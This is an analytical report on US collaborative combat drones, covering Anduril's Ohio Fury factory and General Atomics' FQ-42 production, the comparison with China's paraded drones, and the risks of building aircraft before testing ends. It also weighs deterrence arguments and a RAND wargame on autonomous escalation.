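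In September Meink said that aircraft had begun rolling off both production lines. On 18 September Creech Air Force Base in Nevada received a new FQ-42 for testing, according to *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base* (Stassis, 2026). If it came from the first production lot, General Atomics may have delivered a production aircraft before Anduril, since no Ohio-built Fury is publicly known to have reached the Air Force. The FQ-42 designation doesn't show whether it was a production aircraft, because the existing test aircraft also lost their Y prefix in June.

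General Atomics has claimed a larger capacity than Anduril. Before the YFQ-42A had flown, the company told FlightGlobal that its existing factory space was enough to assemble 18 CCAs a month, or 216 a year. Around the same time, it reported in *GA-ASI Moves Into Ground Testing of New YFQ-42A CCA* that it was building more than 100 aircraft of all types a year. Adding 216 CCAs could mean roughly tripling the work at its plant in Poway, California, unless it cut back on other aircraft. Even so, Anduril has to create a production business, while General Atomics would be expanding one that already delivers large drones every week or so.

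In October 2026 General Atomics chose Spirit Defense, a Boeing company, as its partner for designing and building the FQ-42's fuselage, according to Singsit (2026), in *GA-ASI selects Spirit Defense for FQ-42 combat aircraft fuselage work*. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*, linked the partnership to surging Air Force demand over the next six years. That period ends in autumn 2032, so the new target of 500 was probably a large part of the reason for the partnership.

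The partnership now lets General Atomics add capacity by using another company's factory and workforce. This casts some doubt on the earlier claim of 216 a year, at least if General Atomics meant that it could sustain that rate alone. The partnership also gives Boeing, which lost its bid for Increment 1, a share of the work through a subsidiary.

### Orders and capacity

The Air Force wants to spread 150 CCAs over more than four years. Anduril and General Atomics claim a combined capacity of 366 a year, which would be enough to build 150 in about five months.

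Anduril's share, which is not public, determines how much of the Ohio line this would use. The estimates below assume that Anduril gets half and that the companies start counting from the June contracts. The line's claimed capacity is 50 aircraft a year with one shift, 100 with two and 150 with three.

| If the Air Force buys | Both companies, per year | Anduril's half | Shifts needed in Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
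| 150 by September 2030 | 35 | 17 or 18 | One, mostly idle |
| 500 by the end of 2032, at a steady rate | 76 | 38 | One |
| 150 by September 2030, then 350 more by the end of 2032 | 35, then 156 | 17 or 18, then 78 | One, then two |

Anduril would have far more capacity than the June goal requires. Even if it won the orders for all 150 aircraft, a single shift could build them in three years. The September target would use much more of that capacity, especially if the Air Force buys most of the aircraft after 2030. If "by 2032" means before that year begins, the last row would require Anduril to build about 140 Furys a year, close to its stated maximum.

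Anduril deliberately built its factory ahead of demand. This is less wasteful than it would be for an ordinary aircraft plant, because the Fury line has few expensive machines to sit idle, and most of its unused capacity is second and third shifts that Anduril has not hired. The company also plans to make other weapons in the same building.

The same feature makes the line less useful in an emergency. If a war began and the Air Force wanted 150 Furys a year, Anduril would first have to recruit and train hundreds of people and get its suppliers to triple their deliveries. That would probably take many months, though it would still be much faster than starting without a factory. The Air Force could shorten the wait by paying in advance for more workers or a stock of engines.

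Foreign buyers could make up some of the shortfall. In April 2026 the Netherlands formally joined the Air Force in a partnership to acquire prototype CCAs, according to Air Combat Command. Countries usually buy prototypes in small numbers, so this would not keep a factory busy, but it could lead to a larger order. General Atomics is also seeking European buyers. Its *A New Transatlantic Partnership for European CCA* proposes combining the company's existing drone with European sensors and weapons, starting with its German affiliate. European governments often want some of the manufacturing done at home, which would leave less work for American factories.

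The US Navy and Marine Corps are also planning drone fleets. The Marines have already chosen a different aircraft, the MQ-58 Valkyrie made by Kratos, for their first batch. Trevithick describes the Navy's programme as still at a very early stage and thinks the Air Force's experience could influence what both services buy later.

The bigger uncertainty for Anduril is what the Air Force buys after Increment 1. In late 2025 the service gave preliminary Increment 2 contracts to nine companies it did not name. It originally wanted a stealthy, high-end aircraft for that batch, but reconsidered after wargames suggested large numbers of simpler drones would be more valuable in the Pacific. The Ohio factory would be well suited to building cheap aircraft in large numbers, but another company may win the contract.

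## The gap with China and whether it explains the early start

The official who told The New York Times about the early start called it part of an effort to close the gap with China. That gap could be measured in at least four ways: by the designs each country has shown, the aircraft it is flying, the aircraft its forces have in service, and the number its factories can build. China clearly leads on some of these measures, but its lead on others is doubtful. A factory in Ohio can help the United States catch up on only some of them.

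### The drones shown in Beijing

On 3 September 2025, trucks carried combat drones through Tiananmen Square in a parade marking 80 years since Japan's defeat in the Second World War. *China showcases unmanned aerial combat weapons* (2025), a short item from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, sorted the uncrewed aircraft into reconnaissance-and-strike drones, wingmen, "air-dominance" aircraft and shipborne helicopters. China did not announce designations for most of them, so outside analysts had to identify them from their shapes and the numbers painted on their sides.

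Analysts disagreed on how many new drones were in the parade. Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, counted seven new types of drone, while The Aviationist (2025) counted six new combat drones. Analysts also gave the unnamed designs letters, but not always the same ones. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft*, J. Michael Dahm of the Mitchell Institute said China was apparently working on five wingman-type aircraft, A to E, and that type C had been missing from the parade. But Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft* used "type C" for one of the drones on display. The table below combines these two accounts and identifies the drones by description.

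| Drone | What analysts saw | Closest Western aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 | A stealthy flying wing for strike missions, already known from a 2019 parade | No openly acknowledged American equivalent |
| Larger fighter drone | Tailless, about the size of China's crewed J-10 fighter, apparently supersonic | None in public |
| Smaller fighter drone | Similar features, with wingtips that may fold for use on carriers | None in public |
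| First wingman | Similar to China's earlier FH-97 | XQ-58 Valkyrie |
| Second wingman | A copy of a Western drone (Air & Space Forces Magazine) or a fairly new design (Inside Unmanned Systems) | Possibly Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat |

The Times wrote that Anduril's drones "appeared similar" to the ones in Beijing, but specialists compared the Chinese drones with other aircraft. For example, *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (Aita, 2025), a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, says that a new wingman with a single air intake on top closely resembles the YFQ-42, Fury's rival from General Atomics. The Chinese drones therefore probably resemble Fury more in role than in appearance.

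A parade is good evidence of a drone's size and shape, but of little else. The two fighter drones had realistic engine nozzles, access panels and landing gear, so Inside Unmanned Systems judged them to be either real prototypes or very elaborate mock-ups. The smaller wingmen looked less detailed. The serial numbers pointed to a drone brigade at Hotan, in far western China. Nobody could tell from photographs how autonomous the drones were, and their stealth depends partly on things a camera can't capture.

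Dahm took the side numbers as a sign that the drones might be operational, or at least with a unit that was testing them. He thought China probably had a few of each for tests or training. He saw no sign that front-line units in the Eastern or Southern commands, which cover Taiwan and the South China Sea, had them in any quantity.

Aita reached the opposite conclusion, that it was "highly likely" the new wingman was entering mass production. Before the parade, Major General Wu Zeke had said that all the equipment on show would be Chinese-made and in active service. The drone also belonged to a family its manufacturer had been developing publicly since 2021. Many Western analysts had expected that family to reach large-scale use in 2029 at the earliest. Aita acknowledged that the argument depended on taking the Chinese explanations at face value.

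The GJ-11's history is a useful check on both readings. The one in the parade was a mock-up, according to TWZ's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows*, so Wu's assurance was not literally true of the one on the truck. But three real GJ-11s were at an air base in Tibet that same day, so a mock-up in a parade doesn't show that the aircraft is imaginary.

The GJ-11 also shows how long a drone can take to get from parade to service. China first paraded its current design in October 2019, released official film of it flying in November 2025, and reported its first live-fire strike in November 2026. The Aviationist says China traditionally parades equipment that its military intends to acquire. That seems to have been true of the GJ-11, but good public evidence that the aircraft was close to service came only about six years after the parade. Simpler wingmen could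 take less time, but this history still fits Dahm's caution better than Aita's forecast.

Liang (2026) reports in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* that one of the paraded drones appeared at the Zhuhai airshow ground in early December 2026, still without a public designation. It has an intake on top and may be the wingman Aita described. A second stealthy drone there was entirely new. Fu Qianshao, a Chinese military expert, examined the footage and could not say whether it was a wingman, a reconnaissance aircraft or a practice target.

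### Aircraft in flight

The GJ-11 is again the best evidence for China. A prototype first flew in 2013, and the official film of November 2025 shows the finished aircraft in formation with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D radar-jamming jet. According to Wei in *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone*, it was China's first public footage of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together. Photographs of a naval version in flight and footage of the CH-7, another large flying-wing drone, appeared the same month.

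A year later, China publicised the GJ-11's first live-fire strike and more teaming with fighters, according to *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that two drone operators hit the target with their first shot (*State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone*, 2026). The presence of operators suggests people still control the GJ-11's attacks, as they do Fury's. The Times article quotes two US officials who said China was also developing systems for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input, but it does not connect these systems with the GJ-11.

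However, the GJ-11 is a poor comparison for Fury. Satam (2026), in *Our Best Look Yet at China’s GJ-11 UCAV*, described it as a relatively high-end stealth aircraft, closer to Vectis, a drone Lockheed Martin is developing, than to the cheaper FQ-42A and FQ-44A. The United States has no publicly known equivalent to the GJ-11 in service. TWZ has called this puzzling, since several other countries are investing in similar aircraft.

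The public evidence favours the United States in Fury's class. General Atomics' prototype first flew a week before the parade, and Fury first flew eight weeks after the parade. By November 2026, Fury had launched a missile, flown under the direction of an F-22 pilot and spent months with its future operators. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* quotes Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit, as saying that "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" controlled every sortie at Edwards in April. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026) reports a separate test in which an F-35 flew paired with an older MQ-20 drone standing in for a CCA.

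The best-known evidence for the Chinese wingmen that most resemble these aircraft still comes from a parade and an airshow stand. But the comparison is biased, because the US Air Force and its suppliers announce most of their successes, while China can fly new aircraft for years at remote desert bases before confirming that they exist.

The two air forces also differ on who should direct the drones. China has a two-seat version of the J-20, and its state media say the second crew member can guide uncrewed aircraft. Fu told China Daily that a single pilot would be too busy in real combat. US Air Force officials have said that, in tests, one F-22 pilot could comfortably direct up to six CCAs, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in its parade coverage. Those tests were presumably simulations, since an F-22 pilot did not direct a Fury in the air until a year later, and that flight involved only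 one Fury. Fu's concern is reasonable until someone tests whether a single pilot can direct several drones against a capable opponent.

### Aircraft in service

Neither country is publicly known to have a combat-ready squadron of low-cost drone wingmen. The US Air Force has an experimental unit with test aircraft and does not expect to choose its main software supplier until 2027.

China is probably further along with the GJ-11. The three in Tibet stayed from 6 August to 5 September 2025 at Shigatse, a busy base near the Indian border. TWZ took this as a strong sign that they were at least in operational testing, but said the November film did not prove they were in service. After the film appeared, Song Zhongping, a Chinese military analyst, said the teaming technology was still in a training phase, according to Asia Times. By November 2026 an expert in Global Times thought the GJ-11 had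 "likely" achieved combat capability. Global Times is a state newspaper with an incentive to publish such a claim, but the claim is plausible after a live-fire strike. China may therefore lead here by a small number of expensive aircraft.

The Pentagon's latest public assessment does not settle the matter. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress from the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, mainly covers 2024. In it, the Pentagon wrote that two Chinese companies had flown prototypes of next-generation fighters in December 2024, and that such aircraft would probably be able to guide drones in combat and should be operational by 2035. The J-20 could direct drones much sooner, so the 2035 date does not apply to all Chinese teaming of crewed aircraft and drones. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington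 think tank, highlighted the report's account of China's growing efforts to put AI into uncrewed systems. FlightGlobal found "little in the way of specifics" on aircraft in the report.

### Factory capacity

The Times said that China's "manufacturing dominance" lets it produce autonomous weapons at a scale the Pentagon cannot match. This is very plausible for small drones, which use many of the same parts as consumer electronics. But a stealthy jet needs an engine, landing gear and an airframe that can survive hard turns, so a country that leads the world in small drones will not automatically lead in stealthy jets.

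There is no reliable public figure for how many combat drones of this kind China builds or could build. Anduril and General Atomics together claim they could build 366 CCAs a year. Aita expected China to put rapid growth in numbers ahead of quality while the United States refined its aircraft more cautiously, but gave no production figures.

Chinese aircraft makers have problems too. The Pentagon wrote that China had sought Russian help to build combat aircraft at home, especially with engines, and that Russia had been reluctant to give it. Small drone engines may be easier to make than fighter engines, so Russia's reluctance might slow the GJ-11's escorts more than the drones themselves. Corruption cases have also disrupted the industry. In 2024 Chinese authorities investigated or removed at least 26 current and former senior managers at state arms suppliers. The former head of the main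 state aircraft maker was later arrested, and in January 2025 the J-20's lead designer came under investigation.

Spending is a better guide to overall scale. China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to a consultancy's findings in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). That total covers everything from ships to ammunition, so it is weak evidence about drones in particular, but it suggests that China could pay for a large fleet of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that the United States has run down its weapons stocks and should concentrate on producing "precise mass" systems, meaning accurate weapons that are cheap enough to buy in large numbers. Fury roughly fits that description.

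In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) argues that the American problem is institutional, not technological. Ruzic writes that Western defence programmes usually take five to ten years to go from concept to deployment, and that officials measure accuracy and reliability but should also measure cost per effect and the speed of production. The evidence is weakest on China, where Ruzic says that institutions are opaque and that the analysis infers how they work from what outsiders can observe.

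CCA is partly an exception to Ruzic's complaint, because the Air Force went from prototype contracts to production contracts in 26 months. But engineers started work on Fury in 2019, and seven years later no combat unit has it.

For now, American output depends more on orders than on factory space, so opening the Ohio line early added to capacity that the United States was not yet paying to use.

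### What officials meant by "lagging"

The officials thought the United States lagged in uncrewed combat drones. This is compatible with the Times's statement that the overall leader is unclear, because that statement covers all of military AI, including targeting software and small drones.

The United States appears to lead in some parts of that field. In February 2026 CSET published a study of thousands of Chinese military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Emelia Probasco, one of its researchers, found that China was building systems that mirrored American ones, including a network for linking sensors and weapons around the world, according to the Times. A military usually copies what it thinks its rival does well. Procurement documents are better evidence of what a military lacks than a parade is, because they aren't written to impress foreign guests.

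For combat drones, the officials' judgement depends on which types they counted. After the parade, they could reasonably say that the United States had nothing public to compare with the GJ-11 or the two fighter drones. That claim would have been harder to defend for low-cost wingmen, since an American one had just flown and the Chinese ones were on trucks. The officials may have had classified intelligence that changes this comparison.

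General Kevin Schneider, who commands the Air Force in the Pacific, was more confident in public, saying in the week of the parade that "we will continue to stay ahead of the challenges". Commanders are expected to sound confident, so his statement is only weak evidence against the private view.

### The Pentagon's push

The Times described a wider American push for AI weapons. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed every branch of the military to adopt AI and said they needed to "accelerate like hell". The Pentagon also requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in what the Times called its latest budget. By comparison, the Air Force requested just under $1 billion to start buying Increment 1 CCAs in fiscal 2027.

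The reporters did not name the fiscal year of the $13 billion request. If it was fiscal 2026, which began four weeks after the Beijing parade, officials would have drawn up the request before the drones appeared there.

New buying rules affected Fury more directly. The Air Force calls CCA a "pathfinder" for the Warfighting Acquisition System, the Pentagon's reformed way of buying weapons. At Edwards, the service combined the authority to test an aircraft with the authority to decide how to use it, which normally belong to separate commands. This let operators fly Fury much earlier than usual. Colonel Timothy Helfrich said the arrangement let the service trade one kind of risk against another as it went along. He said an "85% solution" in use today was "infinitely better" than a perfect one that never arrives.

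None of these measures set a date for Anduril to open its factory. Hegseth addressed the military branches, the budget request went to Congress, and the Edwards exercise took place after production had begun. The measures could still have influenced the company, because a supplier has good reason to be ready early if it expects its customer to spend more and decide faster.

China has also become a lower priority in official strategy. Ruzic notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy puts the American homeland and the Western Hemisphere first and deterring China second. The Pentagon wrote in its China report that relations between the two countries were stronger than they had been in many years. Officials can still worry about Chinese drones, but these priorities make an urgent effort to catch up with China seem a little less likely to be the Pentagon's main purpose.

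### Did the gap cause the early start?

The Times's account depends on three claims, any of which could be wrong: officials judged that the United States was behind, they pressed companies to do more, and Anduril started earlier as a result.

There is decent evidence that some officials thought the United States was behind China. Three of them described that conclusion to the Times, and China had shown aircraft that the United States could not match in public. It is less certain that the parade convinced them. According to FlightGlobal, an earlier edition of the Pentagon's China report had already noted "growing numbers of autonomous and teaming systems" at air and trade shows, so the parade may have made an existing worry more urgent.

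There is also on-the-record evidence that officials pressed the companies. Anduril's John Malone told Breaking Defense in March that the Air Force had "really motivated and encouraged industry" to get large numbers ready for battle "within the decade". Malone knew the production plan well and was speaking just before the line opened, but he did not mention China, the parade or a three-month acceleration. The deadline he gave was years away and roughly matches the Air Force's April 2024 target, so he could have said the same thing if China had never held the parade.

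The link between the gap with China and the early start is the weakest part of the argument. The unnamed official did say that the early start was part of an effort to close the gap. The dates also fit. The parade came after Anduril's original announcement in January 2025 and before its January 2026 forecast of an earlier start, and Hegseth's order came in the same month as that forecast.

Hegseth's order probably came too late to matter much, since Anduril was already rehearsing on the factory floor by December. The parade came early enough to have influenced the decision, but so did Fury's first flight in October 2025, which would also have made the company more confident about its schedule. The original target may have been cautious enough that Anduril could beat it without any pressure.

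Anduril announced its Ohio site nearly eight months before the parade. Breaking Defense dates the announcement of the factory to 2024, which probably refers to the general plan before the company had picked a location. The parade therefore can't be why Anduril decided to build the factory, but it could still be why the factory opened in March instead of July, which is what the official's remark was about.

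Anduril's schedule change before the parade is more telling. By January 2025 the company had already brought its planned opening forward by about half a year, from early 2027 to mid-2026, without any prompting from Beijing. The later change of about three months followed the same pattern.

Anduril also wanted a working line to show before the Air Force chose its production suppliers. This commercial motive would have been just as strong if China had not flown or displayed its drones.

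General Atomics was also manufacturing before it had a production order. It faced the same official pressure as Anduril and was competing for the same contracts, so either motive could explain why both companies started early.

By "part of an effort", the official may have meant only that the early start served the aim of catching up with China, not that this aim caused it. China was one of the reasons the Air Force wanted drone wingmen, so an official could truthfully describe almost any progress on Fury as part of the effort, including progress that Anduril made for its own reasons. Showing that the pressure to catch up caused the early start would require evidence that Anduril would have started later without it.

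The early start helped the US catch up with China only in a narrow way. It brought the first Ohio-built aircraft forward by about three months and gave the workers practice, which should help if the Air Force later wants many more. It did nothing to match the GJ-11 or the large fighter drones, where China's lead is clearest, because Fury is a different kind of aircraft.

Anduril would probably have started in the spring of 2026 even without the parade. Official pressure may have brought the date forward by some weeks, or made managers less willing to accept delays. An Air Force request to Anduril dated after September 2025 would be much stronger evidence of pressure than anything published so far.

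## The risks of building before testing is finished

When Anduril opened the Ohio line in March 2026, Fury had been flying for less than five months and had not yet fired a missile. Pentagon officials and auditors call this overlap between testing and production "concurrency". It saves time if the design is sound. Otherwise, the company has to correct the design and repair every aircraft already built.

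### What concurrency cost the F-35

The Pentagon began the F-35 programme in 2001 with a plan to develop, test and build the jet largely at the same time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, worried about that plan from 2005 onward. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012) estimated that the government faced $373 million in retrofits, or changes to finished aircraft to correct faults found in testing, for the first four production lots. That was about $6 million for each of the 63 aircraft. The government's share of cost overruns on the same contracts was another $672 million, although parts shortages and poor quality at the factory caused some of that.

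Some faults appeared in less demanding tests. Engineers found cracks in the bulkheads, internal frames that help carry the aircraft's loads, during ground tests of the airframe. Lockheed Martin then had to introduce a modified design on a production line that was already running. With only about a fifth of the developmental flight testing complete, the Pentagon still planned to buy 365 aircraft for $69 billion before the rest was done.

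Later retrofit estimates were several times higher, presumably in part because they covered more lots. One GAO estimate was $1.7 billion, according to Aviation Week's *GAO Estimates F-35 Retrofit Costs At $1.7B*. The Pentagon's estimate fell by nearly $1 billion between 2012 and 2014, then crept up to $1.76 billion, Inside Defense reported.

These are small sums for the F-35 programme. The $373 million was less than 4 percent of what GAO expected the first four lots to cost. Leaving the aircraft unfixed would be worse. In 2017 Vice Admiral Mat Winter, the programme's head, said his office was considering leaving 108 early F-35s without the upgrades they needed for full combat use, because paying for the upgrades would threaten plans to build more new jets. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described these aircraft as possible "orphans" in *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency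 Orphans*.

F-35 programme officials told auditors that it was reasonable to fix some faults during production, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018). That is fair for minor faults, since stopping a factory is expensive too. But the Pentagon was putting off fixes for some critical faults until after its planned decision on full-rate production, contrary to its general policy. Five years later, Lockheed was building more than 125 jets a year and the Pentagon still had not completed the tests required for that decision, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023).

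### How far the objection applies to Fury

The Air Force deliberately chose to develop and produce CCAs at the same time, and the June contracts cover both. For fiscal 2027, it requested about $1.4 billion to develop CCAs and nearly $1 billion to buy them, according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. Some of the development money is presumably for Increment 2, but the Air Force clearly does not regard development as finished. DefenseScoop reported that a "validation event" would follow in December, more than eight months after the Ohio line opened.

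There is no public independent assessment of Fury. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition of GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* includes CCA among its reviews of individual programmes. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, has no article on CCA either. That omission is unsurprising because the report covers the year to September 2025 and Fury first flew a month later, but it offers no reassurance about the aircraft.

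In fiscal 2025, DOT&E could judge the combat effectiveness of 11 systems, and it rated only four as fully effective. In 10 of its 28 evaluation reports, it lacked the data to reach at least one of its main judgements because the systems were in early fielding or testing. These systems are not a random sample, and most have little in common with a drone. But the results are a good reason not to assume that an aircraft that flies well will also work in combat.

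GAO would probably object to Fury's schedule. GAO (2026) criticised the Air Force for planning to produce new B-52 engines before critical flight tests. However, the Air Force is buying CCA's airframe and mission autonomy under separate contracts, which is similar to what GAO has advised. In July 2026 it recommended that programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes, which CCA may not use, either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately.

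Outside scrutiny of new weapons has also weakened. The Pentagon has restructured its weapons testing office, DOT&E, and dropped some programmes from its oversight list, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to justify steep cuts to the office and his decision to classify weapons reports that used to be unclassified. If testers find a serious fault in Fury, the public may not hear about it.

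### Reasons to expect fewer problems than with the F-35

Fury's prototypes closely resemble the aircraft that Anduril is building in Ohio, so moving to production should cause few surprises. But the production aircraft will also have any fault in the prototypes' design. The F-35's cracked bulkheads, for example, had to be redesigned. Cracks may matter less in Fury, which the Air Force expects to fly fewer hours than a crewed jet, although hard turns put a lot of stress on any airframe.

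Fury is also simpler than the F-35, so less can go wrong. The F-35 programme involved more than 24 million lines of code and three versions of the aircraft, so a fault in one version could force changes to the others. One of its most troublesome parts in 2012 was the display in the pilot's helmet, which a drone doesn't need. Anduril's parts list is short and mostly commercial, so hardware faults should be fewer and cheaper to fix. But commercial parts have been proven only in commercial use, and a fighter turns more sharply than a business jet. No independent tester has published results on how Fury's parts handle such turns.

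Small early orders limit how many aircraft would need repairs. The F-35's first four lots were small, at 2, 12, 17 and 32 aircraft, but the Pentagon limited the benefit by ordering more while testers were still finding faults. The size of Fury's lots is secret. Buying 150 CCAs from two companies by the end of the decade would not require a steep increase in orders, but the newer target of 500 in service by 2032 gives officials a reason to place large orders before testing ends.

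Even then, each Fury would probably cost much less to retrofit than an F-35. If retrofits took the same share of the price as they did in the F-35's first four lots, they would cost at most about $1.1 million per Fury, or $54 million for 50 aircraft. The Air Force could also leave a faulty Fury as it is and use it for training or experiments, which is easier to accept when the aircraft costs a third as much as an F-35.

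Software is the least finished part of Fury, but also the easiest to change on existing aircraft because technicians can load a corrected program without touching the structure. The slow part of a software update is normally certifying that the aircraft is still safe to fly, which discourages further changes after approval. CSIS notes that A-GRA lets the Air Force change separate modules without altering the certified flight software.

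The F-35 again shows the risk. Defense One reported that combat-capable jets with TR-3, an upgrade to the aircraft's hardware and software, were three years late because of faults in both. The Pentagon refused new F-35s for a year, until July 2024, because of chronic delays and cost overruns. In fiscal 2025, the share of time that F-35s could perform all their missions fell to 25 percent. Air Force officials attributed part of that year's decline in readiness to new jets that could not perform their missions because of late software, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

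Fury could have the same problem if no company's mission autonomy is good enough by summer 2027, or if later versions need more computing power than the aircraft has. Anduril would then deliver drones that could fly but not fight. Unless a war came first, this would be less serious than having to rebuild them, because they would become useful once the software was ready.

### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026 a General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, near a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Flights resumed on 21 May, after a safety review and a software update.

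In an interview with Trimble (2026), *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, David Alexander of General Atomics described the background to the autopilot's weight-and-balance error. The company's standard autopilot has flown 9.3 million hours, but on drones that do not manoeuvre hard. For the YFQ-42A, engineers wrote a new one that could make sharp turns without overstressing the airframe. It had flown only about 43 times when Alexander spoke.

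Trimble describes the new software as a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. Such an autopilot uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work backwards from a desired motion to the control movements that should produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, the control movements will be wrong too. The aircraft has very little height to recover just after take-off.

General Atomics had already built several YFQ-42As in low-rate production, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. This is the situation critics of concurrency warn about, in which a serious fault emerges after aircraft have been finished. The company appears to have avoided expensive repairs because the aircraft needed new software, not new parts. A structural fault would have been harder to fix.

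Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash validated the service's approach of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He means that it is better to lose a drone in a test than to leave combat units waiting for one. That choice is much easier than it would be for an F-35 because the drone has no pilot on board. But the approach works only if tests find the faults before combat units depend on the aircraft. Testers found one fault in time, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many remain.

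The crash is only weak evidence about Fury. Anduril designed a different aircraft with its own flight software, and nothing public suggests that Fury has the same error. An exercise with Fury went ahead during the week of the crash. But General Atomics made the error in its fighter software despite long experience with gentler drones, and Anduril, which has less experience with large jets, could also make mistakes.

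There is no public report of a Fury crash, but it takes many flights to show that an aircraft is reliable. If Fury had flown 100 times without a loss, its true loss rate could still be as high as about three in every 100 flights, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The Air Force might tolerate that rate in a test programme, but a combat squadron losing aircraft at that rate would soon run out.

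### Luckey's case for deterrence

Whether these risks are worth taking depends partly on what the Air Force gains by having drones sooner. Palmer Luckey's answer, as he told The New York Times, is that AI weapons can prevent a major war. He invoked "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War idea that neither nuclear power would attack because both would be destroyed. He did not set out his argument in steps, but it needs roughly these premises:

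1. A great power starts a war only if its leaders expect to gain more than they lose.
2. If both sides have enough effective AI weapons, a war between them would cost each more than it could gain.
3. Each side can see roughly what the other's weapons would do.
4. Leaders stay in control long enough to act on that knowledge.

If all four are true, building AI weapons and letting rivals see them makes war between great powers less likely.

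Fury might help convince an attacker that an invasion would fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. The U.S. Air Force makes this case when it says CCAs signal "the futility of challenging U.S. airpower". The comparison with nuclear weapons fits Fury poorly, because mutually assured destruction depended on each side being able to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, and a drone with a few air-to-air missiles poses no similar threat.

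Denial is a more modest aim, and the Ohio factory could contribute to it. An attacker who hopes to win by destroying American aircraft in the first weeks of a war would have to consider how quickly the United States could replace them. A production line that could expand matters more for denial than having the first Fury three months sooner.

Luckey's argument is weaker on what rivals can see. Intelligence officers watch other countries' factories, parades and weapons deals, the Times reported, but much of a drone's fighting ability is in its software, which photographs don't show. China may underestimate Fury and not be deterred, or overestimate it and build more drones of its own, which the United States would then have to respond to.

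Until Fury has performed well in realistic tests, its value as a deterrent depends on China believing in abilities that the Air Force has not confirmed. A convincing public test would probably do more to deter an attack than starting production early. Luckey profits when governments accept his argument, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to want support from people who don't profit from drone sales.

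### Shanahan's warning and the RAND wargame

Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who helped create the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Times that the race he had helped start kept him up at night. He fears a spiral in which each country suspects the other is hiding something, and both respond by fielding "untested, unsafe and unproven systems".

Shanahan and Luckey disagree mainly about how much rivals will know about each other. Luckey expects them to see each other's strength and hold back, while Shanahan expects them to imagine what they cannot see and rush. The secrecy around both countries' programmes supports Shanahan's view. So does the official's explanation of Fury's early start, if fear of falling behind really did bring the date forward.

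But Shanahan's warning is about fielding, and Anduril has only started building Fury early. Trevithick reports that the Air Force has said it hopes to have the first CCAs in operational service towards the end of the decade. Anduril's first production aircraft will go into further testing, which leaves several years to find faults. The warning would apply much more strongly if the Air Force sent Furys to combat units before completing realistic tests, for example to meet the 2032 target.

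Shanahan wants governments to set clear limits before the technology advances beyond their control. The only major US-China agreement on AI weapons, according to the Times, is a non-binding 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and it does not cover drones like Fury.

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that works with the military, ran a wargame to explore how autonomous weapons might affect a crisis. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces. In the episode that the Times described, North Korea fired a missile, and a system operated by the United States and Japan launched an unexpected counterattack on its own. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to "inadvertent escalation".

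Two other findings from the wargame are relevant to Luckey's argument. Players changed their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve, which is dangerous because handing decisions to machines also makes it harder for a country to hold back. RAND also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. One plausible reason is that a government that risks its pilots seems more committed than one that risks only drones.

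A wargame can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked, but this one is weak evidence of how likely that route is. RAND called the work exploratory, and its findings come from one game. The players knew that nobody would die, and the researchers had to decide how imaginary weapons would behave. Different rules could have produced a different ending.

### What human control changes

Under the Air Force's current plans, a person has to authorise Fury's shots, so RAND's North Korean episode could not happen in the same way with Fury. The objection applies directly to weapons that choose targets themselves. US officials told the Times that Russia was building Lancet drones that could choose their own targets.

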